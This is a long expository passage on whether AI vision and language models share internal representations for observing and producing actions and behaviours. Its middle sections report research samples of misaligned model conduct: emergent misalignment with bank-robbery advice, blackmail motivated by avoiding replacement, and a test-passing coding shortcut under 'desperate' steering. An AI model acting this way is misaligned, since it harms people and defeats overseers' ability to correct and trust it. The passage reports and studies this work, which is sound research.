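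Motor features are not always the weakest, either. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words from spoken stories, then used the ratings to relate a storyteller's brain activity to that of her listeners. The human and model results differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. The five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models alone do not explain the contrast with Xu and colleagues' findings. The languages, words and measurements also differed.

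Additional training can bring a language model's motor ratings closer to people's, even though the model has no body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. On new words, the similarity between its sensorimotor distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training it only on Dutch sensory ratings also raised its similarity to people on motor features, from 0.105 to 0.345.

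The Dutch ratings contained no motor information, so the model may already have had motor information that its original answers did not express. Or it may have learned from the ratings how strongly people experience things by touch, and people often handle the things they touch. Converting the same kind of data into questions and answers helped much less, which suggests that part of the original problem was using a rating scale.

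None of these studies tests whether a model understands an action. A model could know that people pour with their hands without knowing why someone is pouring, and it could misjudge how much the torso contributes to "justice" but still know why a guest is stacking plates. The motor ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether a model understands actions, and would remain so if the gap closed.

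### A video model that learned by watching

Video models provide a more direct test because they have to recognise the movement itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, without motor commands or descriptions of what was happening. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers hide parts of a clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers.
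3. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the lists for the hidden parts.
4. Training reduces the difference between the predictions and the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the whole clip.

For example, if the middle of a reach for a cup is missing, the model has to predict that the hand is somewhere between its starting position and the cup. It does not have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

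To test the encoder, the researchers stopped training it and trained a small classifier to name actions from its output. The classifier correctly named the action in 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a collection in which recognising the action usually requires several frames. The best of three models trained on still images scored 55.4% in a similar test. The models had different training data, but the size of the gap in scores suggests that V-JEPA 2 uses movement as well as the appearance of objects. However, its training data included unlabelled clips from the same collection.

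Another test used recordings from cameras that people wore while cooking. The model received a clip that ended one second before an action began, and its classifier made five guesses from 3,568 possible actions, such as "wash sink". The guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Five random guesses would include it about 0.14% of the time.

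The successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), improved these scores only slightly, to 77.7% and 40.8%. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (*JFAA*, 2026) nevertheless used it to win that year's competition on the cooking recordings. They trained only a light classifier on top of the unchanged video model.

### From watching to moving

Assran and colleagues then gave V-JEPA 2 a way to act. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from remotely controlled robot arms. This predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives the current image, the gripper's position and a possible movement, and predicts how the encoder would represent the next image.

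To plan, the system compares these predictions with a picture of the goal. If z_goal is the encoder's representation of the picture and P(a) is the predicted representation after movements a, the system looks for the movements that minimise:

E(a) = |P(a) − z_goal|

It tries many possible movements, carries out the first step of the best plan, looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The table compares it with Octo, a robot policy that had trained on more than a million robot recordings, with 20 attempts at each task:

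| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For picking up and placing objects, the system received two intermediate pictures, one showing the object already in the gripper. This may be why it did better on these tasks than on grasping alone. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

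It is also unclear how much of the success came from training on videos of people. Octo chooses its movements differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the videos. Another model, Cosmos, had trained on 20 million hours of video before the researchers adapted it to the same robot recordings, and it never managed to pick up and place an object. But Cosmos was so slow that it could evaluate only a tenth as many movements at each step.

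V-JEPA 2's fixed encoder is better evidence about whether recognition depends on motor representations. The encoder could support action recognition before the model was trained on any robot data, and it stayed fixed while the model learned to control a robot. Because the robot uses the same encoder to watch and to act, the encoder's units may now have dual responses, but those responses cannot explain an ability the encoder already had.

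### Which grades of comprehension the models reach

V-JEPA 2 clearly reaches the lowest grade, telling actions apart, at least with a classifier trained on the action labels. Artificial systems therefore do not need a dual response to reach this grade.

The cooking test comes closer to measuring whether a model recognises goals, but a model can predict the next action without knowing its purpose. For example, it could learn that people often rinse a sponge after turning on a tap. The test does not include mimed actions or unusual tools, which would help separate the goal from the usual sequence. Planning towards a picture also does not show that the model can identify somebody else's goal, because the researchers supply the picture.

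Neither test requires the model to infer why somebody is acting. The model's predictions also become less accurate further into the future, where longer-range intentions matter most. Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model that could answer questions about videos, and the combined system scored 84.0% on one test of physical and temporal reasoning. This system still could not move, but it could draw on knowledge from text as well as video.

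The ratings do not test the highest grade, using a concept in new inferences. This is easier to test in language models because the experimenter can change the situation in words, for example by asking what someone clearing a table will do if they find the dishwasher full.

### Second-hand bodies

A defender of the sensorimotor account can reply that people with bodies made all of this text and video. Someone who writes that a cup was too hot to hold learned this with her hands. Many of the videos show hands moved by a person's motor system, and in first-person recordings the camera moves with the actor's body. The models may therefore have acquired motor knowledge second-hand. Xu and colleagues mention a similar proposal, that language can act as a surrogate "body" for a model.

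This explanation makes a reasonable prediction. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) argues that if people's use of language encodes bodily experience, sensorimotor information should be recoverable from word statistics. GPT-4's ratings for the hand and arm fit this prediction well.

The semantic reply is that knowledge inherited from people is still knowledge, and that the model uses it without a motor system. People who have been blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, though they have never seen it. Similarly, a model could learn from people's descriptions that a hot cup is hard to hold and use this to predict that someone will put it down.

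I think a fair reading is impossible without separating where knowledge comes from and how an observer uses it.

The sensorimotor account requires the observer to activate its own motor representation in order to understand an action. A model with inherited knowledge has no such representation, unless it has built something equivalent from text or video. Requiring only that a motor system existed somewhere in the history of the data would mean giving up the claim that the observer needs a dual response.

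A critic could still argue that inherited knowledge is too shallow to count as understanding. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that the brain's language system mainly captures how people talk about things, and that deeper understanding requires passing information to other systems. In one of their examples, a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader might wonder whether he scrapes it off with a knife or presses the pieces together.

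Motor regions are only one of the destinations that Casto and colleagues propose, along with systems that represent minds, objects and places. They also describe the evidence for embodied language as unsettled, because some effects depend on the task and others have failed to replicate. Their proposal gives a reason to doubt that word statistics are enough for understanding, but it does not show that the missing part has to be motor.

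### Separating the two replies

The second-hand argument needs predictions that could fail. If its defenders attribute every success to inherited motor knowledge and every failure to the lack of a body, no result could count against the argument.

One experiment would train language models from scratch on different text. The researchers would remove descriptions of how people move from one model's training text, but keep descriptions of what they do, why they do it and what happens next. A second model would lose the same amount of unrelated text. The two accounts predict different results:

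| Questions about an action | If comprehension relies on inherited motor knowledge | If concepts are enough |
|---|---|---|
| How does the hand move? | First model does worse | First model does worse |
| What is the immediate goal? | First model does worse | Little difference |
| Why is the person doing it? | First model does worse | Little difference |

The filtering would be difficult, because people often describe a movement and its purpose in the same sentence. Simulated video avoids this problem. Researchers could train a video model only on simple shapes that take efficient routes to their goals, like the circle in the infant experiment, then test it on new shapes and obstacles. If it identified their goals, it could not have learned to do so from recordings of human movement. A defender might call the program that chose the routes a motor system, but the term would then cover almost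 any method of reaching a goal.

A further experiment could test whether a model recognises actions better when it has motor information of its own. Joint training of a video model and a robot policy has improved recognition, but the policy also supplied the instructions, so the gain may not have come from motor information. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of V-JEPA 2 on the same robot videos, allowing both encoders to change, and train only one of them on the robot's motor commands as well. Both would then process new clips of people that stop before the hand reaches anything, and a classifier would identify the goal. If the copy trained on motor commands did better, the commands would have added something that the videos alone had not.

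## Language model features active in reading and in writing a behaviour

A language model can flatter, threaten or give bad advice, and it can read text in which somebody else does these things. It observes a behaviour when its input describes the behaviour ("he praised her terrible poem") or contains an instance of it, such as a flattering letter. It produces the behaviour when it writes such an instance itself.

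A language model uses the same network to read and to write. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of activations that successive layers update. At every token, the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. When the model reads a user's message, it calculates these probabilities too, but the program ignores them because the next token is already there.

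### The re-reading problem

The words a model writes become part of its input, so a feature that only detects flattery will also be active while the model flatters. Suppose a user shares a poem and the model replies, "What a brilliant poem!" The table gives invented activity levels for two features, one that detects flattery already in the text and one that makes flattery more likely to follow.

| Last token read | Next token written | Detector | Feature that leads to flattery |
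|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the reply | What | 0 | 0.8 |
| What | a | 0 | 0.9 |
| a | brilliant | 0 | 1.0 |
| brilliant | poem | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| poem | ! | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The detector's activity averages 0.3 over the five steps, and the other feature's averages 0.62. The detector is inactive until the model has written "brilliant", so it cannot have influenced the choice of that word. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that both features respond when the model writes flattery.

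Reading causes the opposite problem. If the user pastes in a letter that contains the same sentence, the model still predicts each word before reading it, so a feature that only leads to flattery may be active just before "brilliant". Both features would then pass a simple test for a dual response, although each has only one role.

To rule out re-reading, researchers can measure a feature before the behaviour appears in the text, for example at the colon after the label "Assistant". The user's message should not contain flattery or ask for it. To rule out prediction, they can measure the feature when the model has finished a flattering letter and is about to answer a yes-or-no question about the letter.

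| | Detector | Feature that leads to flattery | Feature with both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message read, flattering reply about to start | Silent | Active | Active |
| Flattering letter read, one-word answer about to start | Active | Silent | Active |

### Encoder and decoder directions

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features instead. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations at one layer from a small number of features, which it selects from a very large set. For activations h, it calculates:

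a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a lists how active each feature is, and σ sets most of these values to zero. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which detects it, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which gives its contribution to the rebuilt activations ĥ.

Suppose h is (3, 1) and a feature has encoder direction (1, 0), bias −1 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Its activity is 3 − 1 = 2, so it contributes 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). Steering with this feature means adding more of its decoder direction to h.

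The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct the activations. This training does not guarantee that later layers use a particular feature, so a researcher has to steer the model with that feature to find out whether it affects what the model writes.

### The toxic persona

The best-known dual-response feature in language models comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. When a user asked the car-advice model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

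To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured the features on 44 test questions before and after the extra training.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and looked for malicious answers.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly in both directions.

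The feature with the strongest effect is the "toxic persona". In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to offensive passages and to instructions to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activity was higher for a randomly chosen instruction of this kind than for a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time.

When the researchers added the feature's decoder direction to the original model, it wrote like a comically evil character. When asked to make one wish, it wished for control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. The feature responds when the model reads a villain's words, and strengthening it makes the model write like a villain.

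It is less certain how active the feature is before the misaligned models start to misbehave. Wang and colleagues averaged its activity over all tokens in the user's message and, in some cases, a reply. Re-reading replies could explain some of the rise in the feature's activity after training if each model received its own replies, but not if both models received the same text.

The model re-reading its own words probably doesn't explain the whole rise. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The feature therefore could not have been responding to clearly malicious answers the model had written. But the score counts only clearly malicious or illegal answers, so the feature might have been responding to milder faults.

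In the steering experiment, the researchers added the decoder direction at every token, including those in the user's question, so the model may have answered differently partly because it processed the question differently. Steering only the question in one condition and only the reply in another would help separate these effects.

One of their checks is closer to a test of reading. They gave the original GPT-4o the finished bad-advice replies and measured how well it predicted each word. Steering the model towards the toxic persona improved its predictions on every collection of bad advice and worsened them on almost every collection of good advice. The feature therefore helps the model predict a bad adviser's words even when the model is not choosing them. It might do so by making harmful words more likely in general, so the result does not show that the model has inferred why the adviser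 gives bad advice.

Other models have similar features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

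This suggests that the models acquired the features by learning to predict what villains say, and that the later training made the features more active in the models' own replies. As with mirror neurons, the fact that the features are learned does not rule out comprehension. But it does explain simply why they are active in both reading and writing, since predicting a villain's next word and writing it require nearly the same calculation.

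### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find a behaviour's direction without a sparse autoencoder. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the method. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and uses this to produce contrasting groups of examples. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

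v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring activity along v and suppress it by steering with a negative multiple of v. A later project made ten such vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, and combined traits by adding and subtracting the vectors.

The same direction can therefore be used to measure a trait and to change it. But the trait measured is the model's own, so this is not yet evidence of a dual response. A researcher could test for a dual response by building a flattery vector from the model's replies and checking whether it is active when the model reads someone else's flattering letter and prepares a neutral answer.

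### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's later work on emotions includes measurements taken before the model starts its reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without using the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed directions that also varied a lot in neutral text.

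The resulting vectors were active in suitable contexts, even when the text did not name the emotion. For example, a message about the death of a dog activated the "sad" vector. In two other messages, identical except for the dose, a user reported feeling great after taking 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose.

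The Tylenol result is good evidence that the model combines the dose with what it has learned about the drug. It does not show that the model attributes terror to the user, who is cheerful. The vector seems to reflect the danger of the situation or the alarmed reply the model is about to write.

Sofroniew and colleagues then used eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone. For example, a user who says that AI makes her nervous should probably get a calm reply. They measured the vectors' activity at the end of the message, at the colon before the reply and during the first 20 tokens of the reply. Activity during the reply correlated more strongly with activity at the colon (0.87) than with activity at the end of the message (0.59).

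The model had not yet written its reply when it processed the colon, so re-reading the reply cannot explain this result. The vectors carry information about the emotion the model is about to express, and also respond to emotions in text it has read. In transcripts of training tasks, most of the strongest activity occurred when the model read emotional content or when its task required emotional writing.

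Steering changed behaviour as well as tone. In one test, the model played an assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the manager responsible was having an affair. In another, it had to write a function that summed a list faster than was realistically possible, although it could pass the tests with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail or the shortcut:

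| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often. In the coding example, steering towards "desperate" led the model to take the shortcut without using obviously desperate language. The vector can therefore influence what the model does even when the model's text does not express the emotion.

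Measuring at the colon is less informative in the blackmail test. Across six versions of the prompt, the "desperate" vector was more active at the colon in versions that led to more blackmail. But at least one scenario included a frantic email from the manager, who begged a colleague to keep the affair private, so the activity might reflect his desperation rather than the assistant's plan. The activity at the colon is also identical for all 50 replies to the same prompt, so it can help predict how often a prompt leads to blackmail but not which replies will contain it.

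Another steering experiment comes closer to testing comprehension. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers steered it only on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score, a rating designed for chess players, by 212 points on average. On the usual scale, this would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to 15%.

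The emotion vectors can therefore affect how the model judges something it has read. But a preference has no correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether the model understood the activities better or worse. A researcher could steer the model in the same way while it answers questions about why a character acted as she did, and check whether it makes more mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection, that these vectors influence the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. This is a reason to doubt that the model has emotions in the biological sense. It matters less to whether the model understands emotions, because someone can understand desperation without feeling it.

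### Whose emotion a vector represents

To find out whether the model uses the same code for its own emotions and other people's, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the emotions of the user and the Assistant varied independently. They calculated separate vectors for each character's emotion during each character's turn. These fell into two groups:

| | During the user's turn | During the Assistant's turn |
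|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Vectors with the same label in the table were very similar, while those with different labels were nearly perpendicular. The vector for an angry user during the user's turn is therefore close to the vector for an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn. But while the Assistant is writing, the model represents the user's anger along a different direction.

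The results were similar when the researchers replaced the two characters with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The code therefore depends on who is speaking. The researchers found no significant code specific to the Assistant, though they could not rule one out.

The shared code for present speakers covers both an angry message that the model reads and one that it writes, so it looks like a mirror response. But the model also predicts each next word while reading the user's turn, so the code might be for continuing text in an angry voice, whoever is speaking.

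A clearer case of observation is when Claude represents the user's anger while writing a calm reply. It represents the Assistant's own anger with a mostly separate code. In this respect, Claude resembles the monkeys whose premotor neurons fired in different combinations for performed and watched actions.

The two codes still have a similar structure. In the code for the present speaker's emotions, for example, fear may be close to anxiety and far from joy, and the same is true in the code for the other speaker's. A flexible mapping could therefore align the codes well, even though a detector trained on one would transfer poorly to the other. The codes may also differ in content, since the researchers suggest that the vector for the other speaker's emotion partly represents how the present speaker might react to it.

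### Input scores and output scores

The persona and emotion studies selected directions that were both active in suitable contexts and useful for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead took random samples of sparse-autoencoder features and scored each feature separately for detection and influence. They examined 2,600 features from the smaller of two Gemma 2 models and 4,200 from the larger.

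Each feature has a list of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would boost most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the proportion of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For example, if 41 of 50 such tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82.

To calculate the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthened the feature. They then took the best-ranked token on the feature's list and calculated:

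P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and, without steering, the best-ranked token on the list, "hair", is 5,000th with a probability of 0.0001. P is then about 0.0001. If steering moves "hair" to first place with a probability of 0.8, P rises to about 0.8, and the output score is also about 0.8.

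The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. Arad and colleagues found that most features scored high on one measure and almost zero on the other. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. In the layers between, both scores were usually low.

Two of their examples show how different the input and output roles can be. A feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" but an output score close to zero. Steering with it had little effect until the researchers made the steering very strong. The model then began to repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

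The "school" example is a problem for any claim that steering identifies a feature's role in producing text. Strengthening a feature that detects certain text can make the model respond as if it had just read that text. The model then writes what normally comes next, which may not be more text of the same kind.

Even the few features that score highly on both measures may not represent the same thing in reading and writing. Some seem to detect one word and predict the word that usually follows it. For example, one feature responds to "contact", but steering with it mainly produces "lenses". It gets a high output score because both words are on the feature's list. Features with higher input scores generally produced words that often occur next to their top token.

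Still, these scores suit behaviours such as flattery or cruelty poorly. Wang and colleagues note that the tokens that activate their persona features often have no obvious connection to the persona. The toxic persona feature might therefore get a low input score even though it reliably responds to villains. It also comes from the middle layer of GPT-4o, a depth at which Arad and colleagues found low scores on both measures in their models. Arad and colleagues' results show that dual responses to particular words are uncommon, but they are weaker evidence against dual responses to broader behaviours.

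*Look Before You Steer* (2026) also found that a feature's activity is an unreliable guide to its influence, although it measured activity over whole tasks. It selected the 300 features whose activity on a task most exceeded their activity on neutral prompts, then discarded those with almost no effect on the output. In a model with nine billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36 did not respond to steering at any tested strength.

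These percentages depend on how strongly the researchers were willing to steer. They also seem inconsistent with Arad and colleagues' finding that steering worked better in later layers. The likely reason is that a late feature can have a clear effect but need stronger steering, because fewer layers remain to amplify it.

Researchers can also miss a dual response if an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features chosen only for their correlation with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and that adding related features can help. For example, one feature might detect flattery while a neighbouring feature promotes it. A researcher who tests each feature separately would then find no dual response, although the group has one.

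### Mentioning a behaviour and engaging in it

A text can mention a behaviour without being an example of it, as when a newspaper quotes a sexist remark to condemn it or a history book describes a massacre without approving of it. A feature that responds to all such texts may represent the topic rather than the behaviour.

The toxic persona feature is active on at least some text that only mentions toxic behaviour. One of the web passages that activated it most strongly was an article about the Ernies, awards that mock sexist public comments. The article quotes such a comment, but its author is not being sexist. One of the sarcasm features is most active on reports of other people's sarcasm, including a sports article about a football coach's interviews. In chats, the same feature is active on instructions to write sarcastically and on the answers that follow.

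Sofroniew and colleagues provide evidence that later layers can make some of these distinctions. When a user wrote about feeling or not feeling an emotion, the early layers responded similarly to the emotion word in both cases. In the late layers, activity remained high when the user said they felt the emotion but fell almost to zero when they said they did not. The early layers therefore seem to register that an emotion is mentioned, while the later layers register whether it applies.

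Negation is an easy case, however, because the sentence states that the emotion is absent. In another test, a speaker described two people with different emotions. When the text later returned to the calm friend, for example, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model can connect an emotion with the right person. But the vector was active because the speaker was discussing the emotion, whether or not the speaker felt it.

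The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks what a character feels even when the character is hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that most strongly activated its directions had little recognisable emotional content. The classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

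A stricter test would put the same threatening sentence into several tasks. A feature for the topic and a feature for engaging in threats should respond differently just before the model answers:

| Task | Topic of threats | Engaging in threats |
|---|---|---|
| Label the sentence as a threat or a joke | Active | Silent |
| Translate the sentence for a police report | Active | Silent |
| Continue the message in the same voice | Active | Active |
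| Recommend a soup recipe from the same email | Weak or silent | Silent |

The translation task is especially useful because the model has to write a threat without threatening anyone. A feature that merely promotes threatening words would be active during translation, while a feature for threatening somebody should not be. The test would establish which behaviour the feature represents, although neither pattern alone would show comprehension.

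### Training a model to overlap

Some researchers have tried to create an overlap to make AI systems safer. In 2024 Carauleanu and colleagues proposed self-other overlap training, which makes a model's representation of itself more similar to its representation of others, in the hope that a model that distinguishes less between itself and others will be less likely to deceive or exploit them. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) classes the idea as a form of altruism.

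In its simplest form, the training adds a penalty for the distance between two sets of activations:

penalty = |h_self − h_other|²

Here h_self comes from text about the model and h_other from matching text about somebody else. The researcher must choose which activations to compare. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) accept that the method can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but object that it relies mainly on intuition and works only if researchers identify the two representations correctly.

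Claude's emotion vectors show how easily this could go wrong. Suppose a model uses one number for the current speaker's anger and another for the other speaker's. While the Assistant writes, the activations are (1, 0) if only the Assistant is angry and (0, 1) if only the user is. The squared distance between them is 1² + 1² = 2. Training could reduce this distance to zero by moving both to (0.5, 0.5), but then the activations would no longer indicate who is angry.

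The researcher might instead compare the Assistant's anger during its own turn with the user's anger during the user's turn. Both would already be close to (1, 0), so the penalty would be near zero. The training could then look successful despite changing almost nothing in the model, whereas the first choice of activations could damage the model's comprehension.

A high overlap after this training would also be poor evidence of comprehension, because the training rewards it directly. The same is true of Rebrová's robot model of grasping. Better evidence would be an improvement that the penalty did not require, such as more accurate answers about what another person wants.

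Kuhn and colleagues propose an alternative to first labelling activations as self or other. They train an agent on one task and use its network as a starting point for modelling whatever else moves in the environment. If the system can predict a moving object by treating it as an agent with somewhat different values, that is grounds for classifying the object as an agent.

In their experiment, the first agent learned to collect food in a 15 × 15 grid. The system then watched another agent head for the lower-left edge while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds, it imitated the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walk would have, and its performance approached that agent's. These results are averages over five runs.

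This is closer to the simulation theory of understanding than self-other overlap training is. But the evidence so far comes from one small grid, and the two agents had similar networks. To show that experience of acting helps, the researchers would need to compare the food-trained starting point with both an untrained one and a network that had learned to predict moving objects without choosing actions.

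## Tests that try to separate recognition from production in language models

If a language model recognises and produces a behaviour by the same means, it should rarely be good at one and bad at the other. Researchers have tested this by giving models both recognition and production tasks, and by examining the internal signals behind each. Their results differ on which ability is stronger, partly because they score the two differently.

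### Writing well and choosing badly

People can usually judge a kind of writing before they can produce it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models may differ from people in this respect, because their training rewards them directly for producing expert-looking text. If g measures how well somebody produces answers and u how well they understand them, the hypothesis is:

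if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here ε is some reasonably large gap. The hypothesis therefore allows a model to understand a good deal, as long as a person who wrote equally well would understand more.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 collections of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and paid workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, it chose the correct answer from several. On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse than they did at choosing them. Both models did so on 7.

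GPT-4 always chose the right summary of an article when the other options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases. If there were five options or fewer, random guessing would have scored above 19%, so GPT-4 must have picked subtly wrong summaries more often than guessing would.

In a second test, the models answered questions about their own text. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. The researchers used only texts that people had judged correct, but the models still often made mistakes and did worse than people on the same questions.

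One reason for the gap is that writing can require less knowledge than choosing. A writer needs to find only one of the thousands of acceptable next lines in a conversation, whereas a judge has to know which of several similar lines is wrong. Someone who has memorised one haiku can produce it on request but may be unable to tell whether other poems are haikus.

Comparing models with people partly deals with this, because people faced the same difference between the tasks. But the human answers came from the original collections, while paid workers chose between answers, so the study does not show how well the same person could do both. Its image tests have a similar problem. One model drew the pictures and others judged them, so a gap between drawing and judging is not a dissociation within one system.

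### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models that can explain a concept but not use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few good questions can reveal the mistake. If a model can pass those questions and still misapply the concept, the same exam is weaker evidence that it understands. They call this apparent understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages of that name.

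They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The next table covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
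| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for the first task because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate so that guessing would give a failure rate of 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling seems to inflate the numbers and makes the tables confusing.

The doubling is defensible because it is equivalent to the correction for guessing used earlier for stroke patients. That correction lowers a recognition accuracy of 72.5% to 45%, the estimated share of questions answered without guessing. The models score 60% at producing examples, so the correction changes their recognition from better than their production to worse.

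The study also didn't measure a human score. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, because experts labelled the biases in posts from a Reddit forum, and people who understand a bias could still disagree about whether a particular post shows it.

Another of their tests compares recognition and production more directly. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged, in a separate conversation, whether its text fitted the concept. GPT-4o's text and judgement conflicted 32% of the time, compared with only about 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The LessWrong post discusses whether such conflicts become rarer with model size or step-by-step reasoning. The rate was lower for DeepSeek-R1, a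 reasoning model, than for DeepSeek-V3 (2% against 6.5%), but it was also only 4.5% for Gemini 2.0, which is not a reasoning model, so reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. A model that treats "cat" and "dog" as rhyming may offer them as a rhyme and later accept them as one. Consistency is necessary for good understanding of a concept but not enough to show it.

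Mancoridis and colleagues also automated a broader version of this test. After a model had answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also wrote and graded deliberately wrong answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. The researchers describe this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own mistake. But the test could also count a careless slip about a family tree as misunderstanding, even if the model understands what a second cousin is.

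### Newer models recognise facts they cannot state

Both of these studies used models that are now old. Work on newer models has found the opposite of the paradox, at least for facts. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested when models learn to state a fact and when they learn to recognise it as true.

Researchers trained models from four open families on 150 invented facts, which the models could not have learned elsewhere. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data contained ten differently worded sentences about each fact, but none of the questions the researchers later asked.

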